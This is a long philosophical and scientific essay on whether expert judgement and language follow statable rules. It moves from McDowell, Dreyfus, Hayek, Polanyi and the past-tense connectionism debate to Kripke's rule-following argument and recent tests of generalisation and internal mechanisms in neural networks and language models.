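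McNaughton and Rawling's *Naturalism and Normativity* offers an analogy with tin openers. Tin openers are physical objects, but the category plays no role in physics. A hand-held blade and an electric machine both count as tin openers because people use them to open tins, and a child who knows about tins and dinner can learn the word from two or three examples. Perhaps right actions form a group in the same way, with a pattern that is easy to see, but only for people who share certain concerns.

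Both sides might be satisfied if moral judgement has a pattern that nobody can state briefly. Suppose a judge looks at 20 yes-or-no facts about each case. A table with a verdict for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations would be a finite list of hard rules. Most such tables have no description much shorter than the table itself, but nobody could learn one of those from a few hundred examples, because the other verdicts couldn't be inferred from the ones in the examples. Judgement that people manage to teach must be more regular than that, though it may still be too irregular to describe on a page. A learner might give each new case the same verdict she would give the most similar case she remembers. That instruction is short, but specifying what makes cases similar could take millions of numbers.

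Such a pattern would give Jackson, Pettit and Smith what their argument requires. It would also fit much of what McDowell says about moral teaching, since a teacher could only offer rough generalisations and examples followed by "and so on". But McDowell also denies that any universal formula captures what a good person thinks, and a table that matched her verdict in every case would be such a formula, however long. He could correctly reply that she does not decide by consulting the table, but it would still match her judgement.

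So the compromise does not fully satisfy McDowell. It leaves a weaker version of his view, in which judgement is codifiable in the strict sense that a finite set of rules could state it, but no person could write out or use those rules. His arguments support this version better than they support the claim that no such rules exist.

### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus concentrated on skills rather than morals. He blamed the difficulties of expert systems on the idea that experts use rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that anything people do in an orderly way can be formalised, meaning written as rules that a computer could use to do the same thing.

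One of Dreyfus's examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to tip over steers into a curve, and at a given angle of lean, doubling his speed makes the curve he needs four times as wide. This formula describes good cycling, but few cyclists have heard of it, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think they apply it unconsciously. He also denied that the laws of physics would justify assuming that cyclists follow rules. Those laws may describe everything that happens in a cyclist's brain without yielding any rules about roads, corners and traffic. Turing's distinction between laws of behaviour and rules of conduct allows for this.

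With his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician, Dreyfus set out five stages of skill in *Mind over Machine*. They can be illustrated with a driver:

1. A novice follows rules that ignore the context, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses signs that she has learned from experience, such as the sound of the engine.
3. A competent driver chooses a plan and organises her decisions around it, but still does so deliberately.
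4. A proficient driver sees at once what matters in a situation, and then works out what to do about it.
5. An expert sees what matters and responds without working anything out.

If this is right, an engineer who asks an expert for her rules will probably get the ones the expert learned as a novice and no longer uses.

The brothers tested the idea by having an international master play chess against a slightly weaker master, with about five seconds for each move, while adding up numbers read to him at about one a second. They reported that he more than held his own, and concluded that an expert can play fluently with no time to analyse problems or make plans.

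The demonstration is some evidence that good chess does not require a player's full conscious attention. It does not show how much the adding weakened the master's play because, as Gobet and Chassy point out in *Expertise and Intuition*, the brothers did not report the difference in strength between the two players or whether the master played differently when he wasn't adding. He may have played well below his usual standard and still been good enough for this opponent. One game with one player also cannot exclude the possibility that he was following rules quickly and unconsciously.

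Gobet and Chassy cite better-controlled work by Robbins and colleagues, who found that a second task led players to choose substantially worse moves if it occupied the part of memory that directs attention. But Campitelli and Gobet found that a grandmaster solved nearly half of the chess problems they set within ten seconds each, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 per cent. Another study found that results at about five seconds a move shared 81 per cent of their variance with ratings from games at about three minutes a move. Strong players evidently see a great deal at a glance, but they also play better when they have time to calculate. *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, a commentary on this dispute, also concludes that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search.

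Dreyfus's evidence also fits a rival account of intuition. The psychologist Herbert Simon proposed that experts have stored many patterns, each linked to a possible action. For example, a certain arrangement of pawns in front of the king may bring to mind a bishop sacrifice. Each link is a small if-then rule that takes almost no time to apply. The Dreyfus brothers objected that a position contains several such patterns, which would suggest several moves, and that Simon had not explained how a player chooses one. They thought a master responds to the whole position. Gobet and Chassy find weaknesses in both accounts. They doubt that the brain recognises a whole pattern at once, citing evidence that people perceive faces and words in a sequence of specialised steps. But their own theory, which extends one that Gobet developed with Simon, is also meant to explain how experts take in a situation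 as a whole.

Dreyfus claimed that programs which search through possible moves, without intuition, could not reach expert level at chess. He was clearly wrong, since in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which played by searching, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That result does not show that Kasparov also chose his moves by searching, so it does not count against Dreyfus's account of human experts.

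### From human judgement to neural networks

If experts do not use rules, something else in the brain must produce their skill. Gobet and Chassy report that the Dreyfus brothers first suggested that the brain recognises patterns in the way a hologram stores an image, then dropped the idea and considered neural networks. By 1992 Hubert Dreyfus had come to doubt those too, and wrote that the revived interest in networks was probably "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". He worried mainly about generalisation, because he saw no reason why a network should extend its training examples to new cases as people do unless it shared their bodies and needs. He had similar doubts about learning by trial and reward, though Stuart Dreyfus was more hopeful about it in 2004.

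*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) lists image recognition, translation, and generating text and pictures among the tasks for which neural networks are most useful. Demichelis takes this as support for Wittgenstein's view that people cannot state strict rules for using words. Engineers turned to learning from examples because listing the rules was not feasible, and perhaps impossible.

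Demichelis, a philosopher at the University of Turin, then argues that nobody will be able to extract complete rules from trained networks. He compares a network in training to Quine's imagined linguist, who visits an unknown people. When someone points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", the linguist cannot tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Similarly, an image classifier whose training photographs show wolves only in snow may learn to identify wolves by the snow. Following Wittgenstein, Demichelis holds that people learn to apply words through use rather than by following a rule, since any such rule would itself need interpreting. Because networks also learn from examples, he thinks it makes no sense to look for the rule by which a network calls an animal a cat.

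Demichelis also compares explanations to a map in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which is as large as the empire it depicts and which later generations find useless. He argues that an explanation of a network must leave things out, or it will be as hard to follow as the network. He concludes that only partial interpretations are possible, but that people should still seek them, especially where a system may discriminate against someone.

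The obvious objection is that a trained network is itself exact arithmetic, and a processor needs no further rule to tell it how to multiply. Learning from examples does not prevent someone from finding a readable rule either. The network with two hidden units that decided on loans could have acquired its nine numbers through training, yet two lines reproduce it exactly:

- If debt is 30 or less, lend when income exceeds debt by more than 30.
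- If debt is above 30, lend when income exceeds one and a half times the debt plus 15.

These lines give the network's answer for every possible applicant and are much easier to follow than its hidden units. If this doesn't work for large networks, the reason must be their size or how they represent things, since small networks learn from examples too.

Demichelis accepts part of this, granting that someone could see all of a network's calculations and still not comprehend them. If so, his conclusion is about what people can understand, and he has not shown that no rule exists. Partial interpretations can also be accurate about the part they cover. Someone who discovers that the classifier relies on snow knows very little about the whole network, but can predict that it may mistake a husky in a snowy field for a wolf, and test this with a photograph.

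## The view that decisions follow regularities nobody can state

A cyclist who has never heard of the formula for balancing still steers in close agreement with it. Hubert Dreyfus took this as a sign that skill does not need rules. It also suggests a position between his and Feigenbaum's, that her steering follows a law, but not one she has as a rule or could recite. People who hold this view think much of human judgement is similar, such as judging that a face looks worried or a contract is unfair.

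People who hold this view disagree about who cannot state the regularities. Some say only that the person deciding cannot. Others add that a scientist who measured everything in the brain could write the laws down as numbers but not translate them into terms such as "debt" or "promise".

### Following rules without knowing them

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *Rules, Perception and Intelligibility* (1962) begins with small children, who speak using rules of grammar they are wholly unaware of. Hayek gave carving, skiing and tying knots as similar examples. People who know how to do these things follow rules that "we need not be able to state in order to obey".

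Hayek borrowed an example that Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage had used to defend expected utility. An observer could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the best line, judges every angle exactly by eye and calculates instantly. Friedman and Savage needed the formulas only to predict the shots. Hayek was interested in what guides the player, and joked that a being of higher intelligence would probably describe the player as acting as if he could think.

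The essay *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* asks whether a cyclist is more like a falling stone, a soap-bubble computer, or a cook who unconsciously follows a recipe. A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape with as little area as possible. The film calculates nothing, but a person can use it to find a shape that a mathematician would otherwise have to calculate. Hayek's examples are compatible with both the soap film and the cook.

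Hayek thought that unstated rules also govern perception. A child who cannot state a rule of grammar notices when someone else breaks it. People can see that a stranger is frightened, or is waiting for someone, without being able to say how they can tell. A girl who copies her uncle's walk sees his legs but feels her own, so she has to match a pattern she sees with one she feels, though she could describe neither. Hayek cited an experiment on monkeys that had learned to open a door after two flashes of equal length, but not after two of unequal length. They immediately responded in the same way to sounds, so they had learned something more abstract than a reaction to light.

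Hayek suggested that a sense of justice, like a feel for language, may be an ability to follow rules that nobody has formulated. According to Gray (1982) in *F.A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*, he also argued that some of these rules can never be stated, which would mean that a mind cannot fully explain itself.

The weakness of Hayek's account is that he used "rule" for almost any pattern of movement or principle of order. By that definition, almost all skilled behaviour would follow rules. It would cover a child's speech whether she unconsciously applies something like a written grammar, as Chomsky supposed, or does something quite different that a grammar merely describes.

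In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) tried to explain why people cannot report what guides them. He started from "things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to keep afloat when swimming. He called this knowledge tacit and explained it by two kinds of awareness. Someone reading a letter has focal awareness of the news in it, and only subsidiary awareness of the marks on the paper, which she relies on to get the news. If she turns her whole attention to the shape of each mark, she loses the sense of the sentence. Polanyi held that people can tell what they attend to focally, but are uncertain or ignorant of what they only rely on.

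This explains why someone cannot describe a clue while using it, but the clue may still be easy to describe. The reader can go back and study the letters, and an observer can work out that a swimmer stays afloat partly by never emptying his lungs. Polanyi's argument therefore supports the claim that people exercising a skill cannot state what they rely on, but it gives much less support to the claim that nobody could.

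### Rules as approximate descriptions

Connectionists model thinking with networks of simple units, like the hidden units in the loan network, that pass numbers to each other along weighted connections. In the models Smolensky describes in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the numbers correspond to features much finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. A concept such as "cat" is a pattern of activity across many units (Barry Smith, *The Connectionist Mind*, 1997), and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

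Smolensky agreed that people sometimes follow explicit rules. Beginners learn from them, and scientists need them because other people can read and check them. But he did not think experts apply the beginner's rules quickly and unconsciously. He proposed that only an account at the level of the fine-grained numbers can describe intuition precisely and completely, and that rules stated in ordinary concepts approximate the same process, as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

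One of his examples was a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current if a resistance increases. The network does not contain Ohm's law. Its weights encode many soft constraints on which changes go together, and stronger constraints can outweigh weaker ones. If the question is consistent and the network has enough time to settle, its answers agree with Ohm's law. With less time or a contradictory question, it still gives the answer that satisfies most of the constraints, whereas a program that applied the law strictly might give no answer. The law therefore describes the network's behaviour under good conditions without guiding it, and the weights determine what the network does in other conditions.

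Smith thought that engineers who had trained a network to transcribe standard English would have to start again to handle a Welsh accent, because they did not know what its weights meant and so could not adjust it systematically. Engineers now adapt trained networks by training them a little further on new examples, which does not require understanding the weights. The weights are still obscure, but this is a smaller practical problem than Smith feared.

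Dean W. Ball's *On AI "Black Boxes"* applies Hayek's idea of a spontaneous order, an organised system that nobody organised, to modern neural networks. Training searches for weights that work, whether or not anyone can understand them, and Ball expects much of the result to have no readable explanation. He also draws on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that in some systems, even someone who knows all the rules can find out what will happen only by running every step. A trained network might be like this, but Ball's comparison with other spontaneous orders does not prove it. He also says that researchers had been more successful than he expected at identifying readable features inside language models.

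### A network learns the past tense

Psychologists and linguists have argued about these ideas mainly through the English past tense. Most verbs form it by adding -ed. Fewer than 200 do something else, and many of these fall into families, such as "sing" and "sang", "ring" and "rang". Children often say "went" at first, later say "goed" for a while, and then return to "went". They also add -ed to words they have never heard. When the psychologist Jean Berko told children in 1958 about a man who knew how to "rick" and asked what he did yesterday, most said "ricked". This suggests that children discover a rule, apply it too widely, and then learn the exceptions.

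David Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built a network that did much the same with no rule for -ed and no list of exceptions. It had 460 input units for the sound of the verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, giving 211,600 adjustable weights.

They coded each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" has three sounds, roughly k, ay and m, so its triples are start–k–ay, k–ay–m and ay–m–end. Each unit stood for a more general pattern found in such triples, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow through the mouth. A verb switched on all the input units whose patterns it contained.

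Each output unit then added up the weights from the active input units and compared the total with a threshold. If the total equalled the threshold, the unit had a 50 per cent chance of switching on. A total 3 above the threshold made the chance 95 per cent, and a total 3 below made it 5 per cent. After each attempt, the training program adjusted the weights leading into any output unit that was wrong, much as in the loan example. A separate procedure turned the output pattern back into a word.

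Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through them ten times. They then added 410 more, 334 of them regular, and went through the whole set another 190 times. The network handled the first irregular verbs well, began to add -ed to them when the new verbs were added, and gradually returned to the correct forms. By the end it was almost perfect on all 420. When tested on 86 verbs that were not in the training set, it set 92 per cent of the output features correctly for the regular verbs and 84 per cent for the irregular ones.

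Rumelhart and McClelland argued that the rule "add -ed" described what their network did but appeared nowhere in it. The same weights produced both "looked" and "went". When many small influences all favoured -ed, their total was far above the threshold, so the network added the ending almost every time, as if it were obeying a rule.

### Pinker and Prince's reply

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, concluded that the network was a poor model of a speaker. It failed to produce the correct past tense for about a third of the 72 new regular verbs. It produced nothing for "jump" or "pump", gave "squakt" for "squat" and turned "mail" into "membled". The figure of 92 per cent did not reflect these failures because it measured correct features, and a word can be wrong even if most of its features are right.

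The coding also made some words impossible to tell apart. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same triples: start–a–l, a–l–g, l–g–a, g–a–l and a–l–end. The longer word repeats three of them, but the network recorded only whether a triple was present. Pinker and Prince added that the network could have learned to reverse every word as easily as to add an ending, though no known language forms a tense that way.

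The network received only sounds, so it had to give "break" and "brake" the same past tense. Speakers also take a word's origin into account. They say that a hockey player who hit an opponent with a raised stick "high-sticked" him, not "high-stuck", because the verb comes from the noun "stick". John McCarthy's *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) calls this example "even more telling" than words with special pronunciations. McCarthy thought Smolensky had dealt with neither.

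Pinker and Prince also doubted that the network learned verbs the way children do. It began producing errors like "goed" when the experimenters suddenly switched its training from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs. Records of what children hear and say show no such switch at the age when children start making these errors.

In their alternative, a speaker looks in memory for an irregular past tense and uses it if she finds one. Otherwise, she adds -ed. A child who says "goed" has learned the rule but failed to retrieve "went" that time. On this account the mistake should be fairly rare, and in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, Gary Marcus and colleagues (1992) found that it was, with a median rate of 2.5 per cent of irregular past-tense forms in the recorded speech of 83 children.

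Pinker and Prince accepted that the memory for irregular verbs works by association, much as a network does. This explains why people may suggest "splung" as the past tense of an invented verb "spling". The remaining dispute was about whether adding -ed requires a separate rule. Several of their objections applied only to this particular network. A network with a better code for sounds, and some information about meaning, could distinguish *algal* from *algalgal* and "break" from "brake".

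### Later networks and the return of analogy

Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell (2018) repeated the experiment with better tools in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Cognitive Science*. Their network read a verb one sound at a time and wrote out the past tense the same way, so it did not need triples. They used about 4,000 English verbs and kept a tenth for the final test. The network formed the past tense of about 99 per cent of the unseen regular verbs correctly, but of fewer than a third of the unseen irregular ones. The low score on irregular verbs is partly excusable, because nobody can know in advance that the past tense of "go" is "went". The network usually erred by adding -ed, as children do. For some verbs, it switched back and forth during training between forms such as "clinged" and "clung", without any sudden change in the examples.

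This answered the objection that a network could not learn the regular ending reliably without a built-in rule, but it left open whether people learn it the same way. In *Are We There Yet?*, Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater (2019) trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting weights. How closely it matched people's answers for invented verbs varied considerably from run to run. Even the combined runs matched people's answers less well than an older rule-based program did.

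Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had published that program in 2003. It compared verbs with similar sounds, formed many overlapping rules for -ed rather than one, and scored each rule by how reliably it worked. Albright and Hayes found that people prefer the regular ending more strongly for invented verbs that resemble a group of real verbs that are all regular. Such resemblances should not matter if speakers simply add -ed when memory supplies no past tense form. So the best rule-based account had become closer to a large set of numbers fitted to examples.

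Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, asked whether a language model forms new words by rules of this kind or by analogy with stored words. They studied how adjectives become nouns. Adjectives ending in -able nearly always take -ity, as in "availability", and those ending in -ish nearly always take -ness. Those ending in -ive or -ous can take either, as in "selectivity" and "aggressiveness". The researchers gave 200 invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", to GPT-J, a language model from 2021. Because GPT-J's training text is public, they could fit both Albright and Hayes's rule learner and an analogical model to the words it had learned from.

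The analogical model compares a new word with every stored word and gives closer ones more influence. Suppose "cormasive" had five neighbours, two that take -ity at a distance of 1 and three that take -ness at a distance of 2. If similarity is e<sup>−distance</sup>, the support for -ity is 2 × 0.368 = 0.736 and the support for -ness is 3 × 0.135 = 0.406, so -ity gets 64 per cent of the total. A single rule covering all five words would favour -ness by three to two. If one of the -ness words were ten times as common as the others, and every occurrence counted separately, the support for -ness would rise to 1.62 and the share for -ity would fall to 31 per cent.

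The rule learner and the analogical model predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for adjectives ending in -able and -ish, but the analogical model was much more accurate for those ending in -ive and -ous. Hofmann and colleagues also examined about 50,000 real adjectives and found that GPT-J's preferences depended on how common each word was, even where the ending was completely regular. They concluded that GPT-J formed nouns from adjectives by analogy.

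The results with -ive and -ous are better evidence for this because they involve words that GPT-J could not have memorised. An effect of frequency on real words is weaker evidence, since a speaker with a perfectly general rule could show it too, by remembering common words individually. Hofmann and colleagues also argue that GPT-J generalises from every occurrence of a word in its training text, whereas people generalise from a mental dictionary with one entry for each word.

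### What the view concedes

The analogical model is a short formula applied to a very large store of words. Together, the formula and the store would be a finite set of instructions, like the table of a million verdicts, so word formation would be codifiable if they reproduced every choice. Supporters of the middle view can accept this, because they already hold that behaviour is lawful. They can also accept that short rules often predict behaviour well, and that beginners and people reasoning deliberately follow rules. But they deny that the complete instructions would give anyone a reason she could recognise as her own. No speaker surveys thousands of adjectives and adds up their similarities, at least not in any way she could report.

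They concede to McDowell and Dreyfus that an interviewer will not extract an expert's skill as a list, and that any list short enough to use will sometimes give an answer the expert would reject. But they do not conclude from this that judgement has no complete description. The past-tense networks produced regular endings, exceptions and childlike mistakes by arithmetic alone, without being given a grammar.

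This view would be weakened if a regularity that nobody can state today turned out to have a readable form. Researchers who trace the circuits that language models use for arithmetic are looking for such a form. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-J's outputs with those of two models, but different procedures can agree on every output anyone has checked, so matching outputs would not prove that GPT-J uses the same procedure as either model.

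## Whether past behaviour settles which rule is being followed

Two procedures can agree on every case anyone has checked and differ on the next one, so an observer may be wrong about which one a person is following. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke went further and argued that nothing about a person makes it true that she was following one rule rather than another. He found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though he doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of his version. If the argument is sound, it is a problem for anyone who thinks that rules guide people's decisions, because there is no fact about which rules those are.

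### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Now she adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He claims that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which Kripke defined like this:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 31 and 45 | 76 | 76 |
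| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

She could have added all 3,249 pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, and her answers would still fit both plus and quus. The choice of 57 makes no difference, because everyone has added only finitely many numbers and the sceptic can always set the threshold just above the largest.

The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he disputes that "plus" meant the sum when she used the word.

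She might reply that she learned a method, not a list of answers. She writes one number under the other, adds each column and carries. But she has also used the word "carry" only finitely often. Perhaps she meant "carry, unless either number is 57 or more, in which case write 5". If she produces a further rule for understanding "carry", the sceptic can ask what she meant by the words in that one. (Wittgenstein himself thought that a person can grasp a rule without interpreting it.)

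### A question about facts

Kripke's sceptic claims that there is no fact about which rule the woman is following. On this view, her case differs from the ordinary problem of fitting a curve to a few points. An astronomer with ten sightings of a comet can fit many orbits to them and may pick the wrong one, but the comet has an actual orbit that makes his choice right or wrong.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic grants that her memory is perfect and her arithmetic sound. He also lets her cite any fact, including facts about her private thoughts, so he isn't relying on the limits of what others can observe. The fact she cites must make it true that she meant plus and not quus, and it must show why she ought to answer 125. If she meant plus but wrote 115 because she was tired, 115 would still be wrong. Kripke called the relation between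 meaning and future action "normative, not descriptive", and predicting what she will write does not establish what she should write.

Kripke thought that answering the sceptic by saying plus is simpler than quus missed the point. Simplicity can help the astronomer choose between two hypotheses about the comet, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function she meant. The philosopher David Lewis gave simplicity a bigger role. He held that some functions are more natural than others, and that a word means the most natural one that fits its use well enough, so naturalness partly makes it true that she meant plus. But people do follow untidy rules. A car park attendant may add up hourly fees and charge no more than £57 a day. If nobody has yet stayed long enough to reach the limit, his past charges fit plain addition just as well. The difference between the two rules lies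 in what he would do when somebody stays longer, and Lewis's account must allow for that.

### What she would have answered

The most popular reply is that she was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her to add 68 and 57. This disposition was a fact about her, just as fragility is a fact about a glass nobody has dropped, and it fits plus but not quus.

Kripke made three objections to the view that a person's dispositions settle which rule she is following. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before hearing all of their digits, yet addition has a value for those too. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always left out a carry, as the respondent in Turing's dialogue did once, would be disposed to give wrong answers, and people would not normally conclude that she was giving right answers to a different question. Third,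 describing what she would say does not establish what she should say.

Someone could reply that she would give every sum correctly under ideal conditions, with a longer life and a bigger brain. Kripke answered that nobody knows what a person would do with a brain stuffed with extra matter, and that she might go mad. If "ideal" means "such that she gives the sum", the reply assumes that she meant plus, which is the very point in dispute.

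Jared Warren, in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), argues that Kripke attacked too simple a version of this reply. A disposition to add long numbers can consist of dispositions to take small steps, one after another. In column addition, each column holds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible columns. She is disposed to handle each one correctly and then move one place to the left. These habits don't depend on how long the numbers are. To follow quus she would also need a habit of checking whether either number is 57 or more, and whether she has that habit is a fact about her now.

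This seems to go most of the way towards distinguishing plus from quus, at least for someone who adds in columns. It helps less with mistakes. Suppose that whenever she adds 9 and 8 with no carry, she writes 6 and carries 1, even when she is rested and checks her work. Her dispositions are definite, but they don't determine whether she is adding badly or correctly computing a slightly different function. Most people would say she is adding badly, because she learned the word "plus" from people who write 7 and she means to do what they do.

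### Other people

Kripke accepted that no fact about the woman alone settles what she means. His solution was to ask instead when other people are entitled to say that she means plus. They are entitled to say so when her answers agree with theirs often enough. A teacher accepts that a child has learned to add once the child gets enough sums right and makes only the kinds of mistake that adders make. A person entirely outside such a practice could not be right or wrong about a rule, because whatever seemed right to her would count as right.

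A community is finite too, so the sceptic can put his threshold above the largest number anyone has ever added. Blackburn argued in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that the community ultimately does no better than the isolated speaker. Kripke could reply that he never claimed to have found a fact, only to describe how people use the word "means". That reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why 125 is right, and it makes it hard to say that a whole community has got a sum wrong.

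Philosophers still disagree about whether past behaviour settles which rule a person is following. Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that Kripke's book has prompted almost as much writing as Wittgenstein's own. Warren's reply is probably the most useful for the claim that rules guide decisions, because it locates the difference between two rules in habits that a psychologist could test. However, it gives no way to tell which of a person's stable habits are errors.

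### When a machine malfunctions

Kripke argued that the sceptic's problem applies to machines too, even though an engineer can open one and read its program. A program on paper is a string of symbols, and the sceptic can ask what they mean. A program in a machine is a physical object, which is finite and can break when wires melt or gears slip. If a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, it could be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine, and its parts obey the laws of physics either way. People call it broken because they know what its designer intended, but the sceptic's original question was about what makes it true that a person intends one rule and not another.

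In 1994, for example, a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor returned slightly wrong answers to some divisions. A table built into the chip lacked five entries. Each chip did exactly what its layout required, which was to compute a function that agrees with division in nearly every case. Customers called this a fault because Intel had sold the chip as one that divides correctly.

### What the weights of a learned model settle

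It is easier to find out how a learned model would respond to a new input than how a person would, because anyone with the weights can run the model and see. But no designer wrote down the function the model is meant to compute.

Suppose the loan network with two hidden units was trained on records in which no borrower had a debt above 40. Those records fit both the rule the network learned and the same rule with "refuse everyone whose debt is above 40" added. The network would still lend to an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 45. The weights determine that decision, but whether it is a mistake depends on what the bank wanted, and the bank may never have considered such a case.

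The standard is even less clear for language models. Their training text contains wrong sums as well as right ones, and the usual first stage of training rewards a model for predicting both.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to these models directly. They compare the training data to the woman's past sums, and conclude that a high score on any fixed set of test questions does not show that a model has acquired a rule. They also contrast models with speakers. Other people go on correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test faces a frozen list of right answers. (The contrast is weaker in practice, since developers retrain models after users complain.)

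One of their experiments comes close to producing quus. They trained small models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of sums the models got entirely right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
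| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with aligned columns | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

In the third row, Barman and colleagues gave the model extra information about which digits belong in the same column, but no instructions for carrying. The same model then did far better on numbers longer than any it had trained on. So how it continued depended on this extra information as well as on the examples. Similarly, a child who learns to add from a few dozen sums must already have something that favours plus over quus.

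### Ten models and a supplied rule

Barman and colleagues also tested ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model. The researchers switched off the mode in which the Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best current systems can do.

The researchers first used 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest at $17 each. The model had to turn the egg problem into a formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to the blanks, which gives 205 × 17 = 3,485.

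Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored almost the same, 91.6 and 90.2 per cent, when they solved the second problem of each pair directly. When they had to write the formula and then use it, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. Qwen3-32B's score on this formula task fell to 43.5 per cent when the quantities had up to 13 digits. It found the right formula for 191 of the problems, and got 181 of those answers right with the original numbers but only 90 with the large ones. Much of this drop comes from difficulty with long multiplication and division, since Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3 per cent when it solved the problems directly with the same large quantities.

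For the other test, they wrote out a rule for addition in the prompt and asked the models to apply it step by step. Each step adds the last digit of each number and the carry, puts the last digit of the sum at the front of the answer so far, and passes the remaining digits and the new carry to the next step. For 95 + 17, the first step gives 5 + 7 = 12, so the answer so far is "2", the carry is 1, and 9 and 1 remain. The second step gives 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the answer so far is "12" and the carry is 1. No digits remain, so the carry goes in front to make 112.

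Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of the sums right when the numbers had 5 digits and 39 per cent when they had 35. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero. These declines alone do not show that the models lacked the rule, because anyone who makes occasional slips will do worse on longer sums. A person with a 2.1 per cent chance of an error in each column would get 90 per cent of 5-digit sums right and 48 per cent of 35-digit ones. Qwen3-32B's decline is not much steeper than that. The same calculation predicts 25 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B at 35 digits, so its fall to zero is much steeper than occasional slips would produce.

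The written steps are better evidence. Barman and colleagues report that only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct 5-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. An appendix to the same paper appears to conflict with this figure, reporting that even a more lenient comparison found no correct execution. Across all lengths, only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the result its last written step would give. For 55900 + 40560, the model put a 0 at the front of the answer at every step, which should have led to 100000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96460.

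Qwen3-32B usually reached its right answers without following the rule in the prompt. The rule still seems to have helped, since at 35 digits the model scored 39 per cent with it and 26 per cent when asked only for the sum.

Tests of this kind can rule out particular rival rules, which is usually what a user who wants to rely on the model needs. They don't answer Kripke's sceptic, because even if a model had written every step correctly in every test, its record would be finite and some deviant rule would fit it.

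### Experiments inside a network

Researchers can rule out more rival explanations by changing things inside a network. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 small networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

To find out which units stored the running result, the researchers let a network read two different openings and swapped some of its units' values between them. Suppose it reads 110, which has an even number of 1s. The researchers replace the values of two units with those the same units had after the network read 100, which has an odd number. The network then reads 101. If those two units store whether the count so far is odd or even, the network should output "odd", as it would for 100101, which has three 1s. Without the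 swap, it would output "even".

He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Perfect accuracy therefore did not determine how many units were needed.

Similar differences appear in language models. Given the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, needed three attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. Five models of the same design, differing from each other only in their random starting point, each needed two. These counts depend on the success rate required. The best three heads in GPT-2 small worked 90.5 per cent of the time, so requiring 91 per cent would have raised its count to four.

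He and colleagues also proved when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism. Imagine every mechanism that would make the claim false, and take the one that is hardest to tell from the real one. Let D* be the average amount of evidence that one trial of the best available experiment provides against this rival. If D* is zero, the experiment would look the same under both mechanisms and no number of trials will help. Otherwise, a test that is sure to confirm the claim eventually, and has at most a probability α of confirming it when it is false, needs on average at least

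ln(1/α) / D*

trials. The reason is that evidence adds up. With α at 5 per cent, the experimenter needs odds of 20 to 1 against the rival. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and each trial contributes D* towards it.

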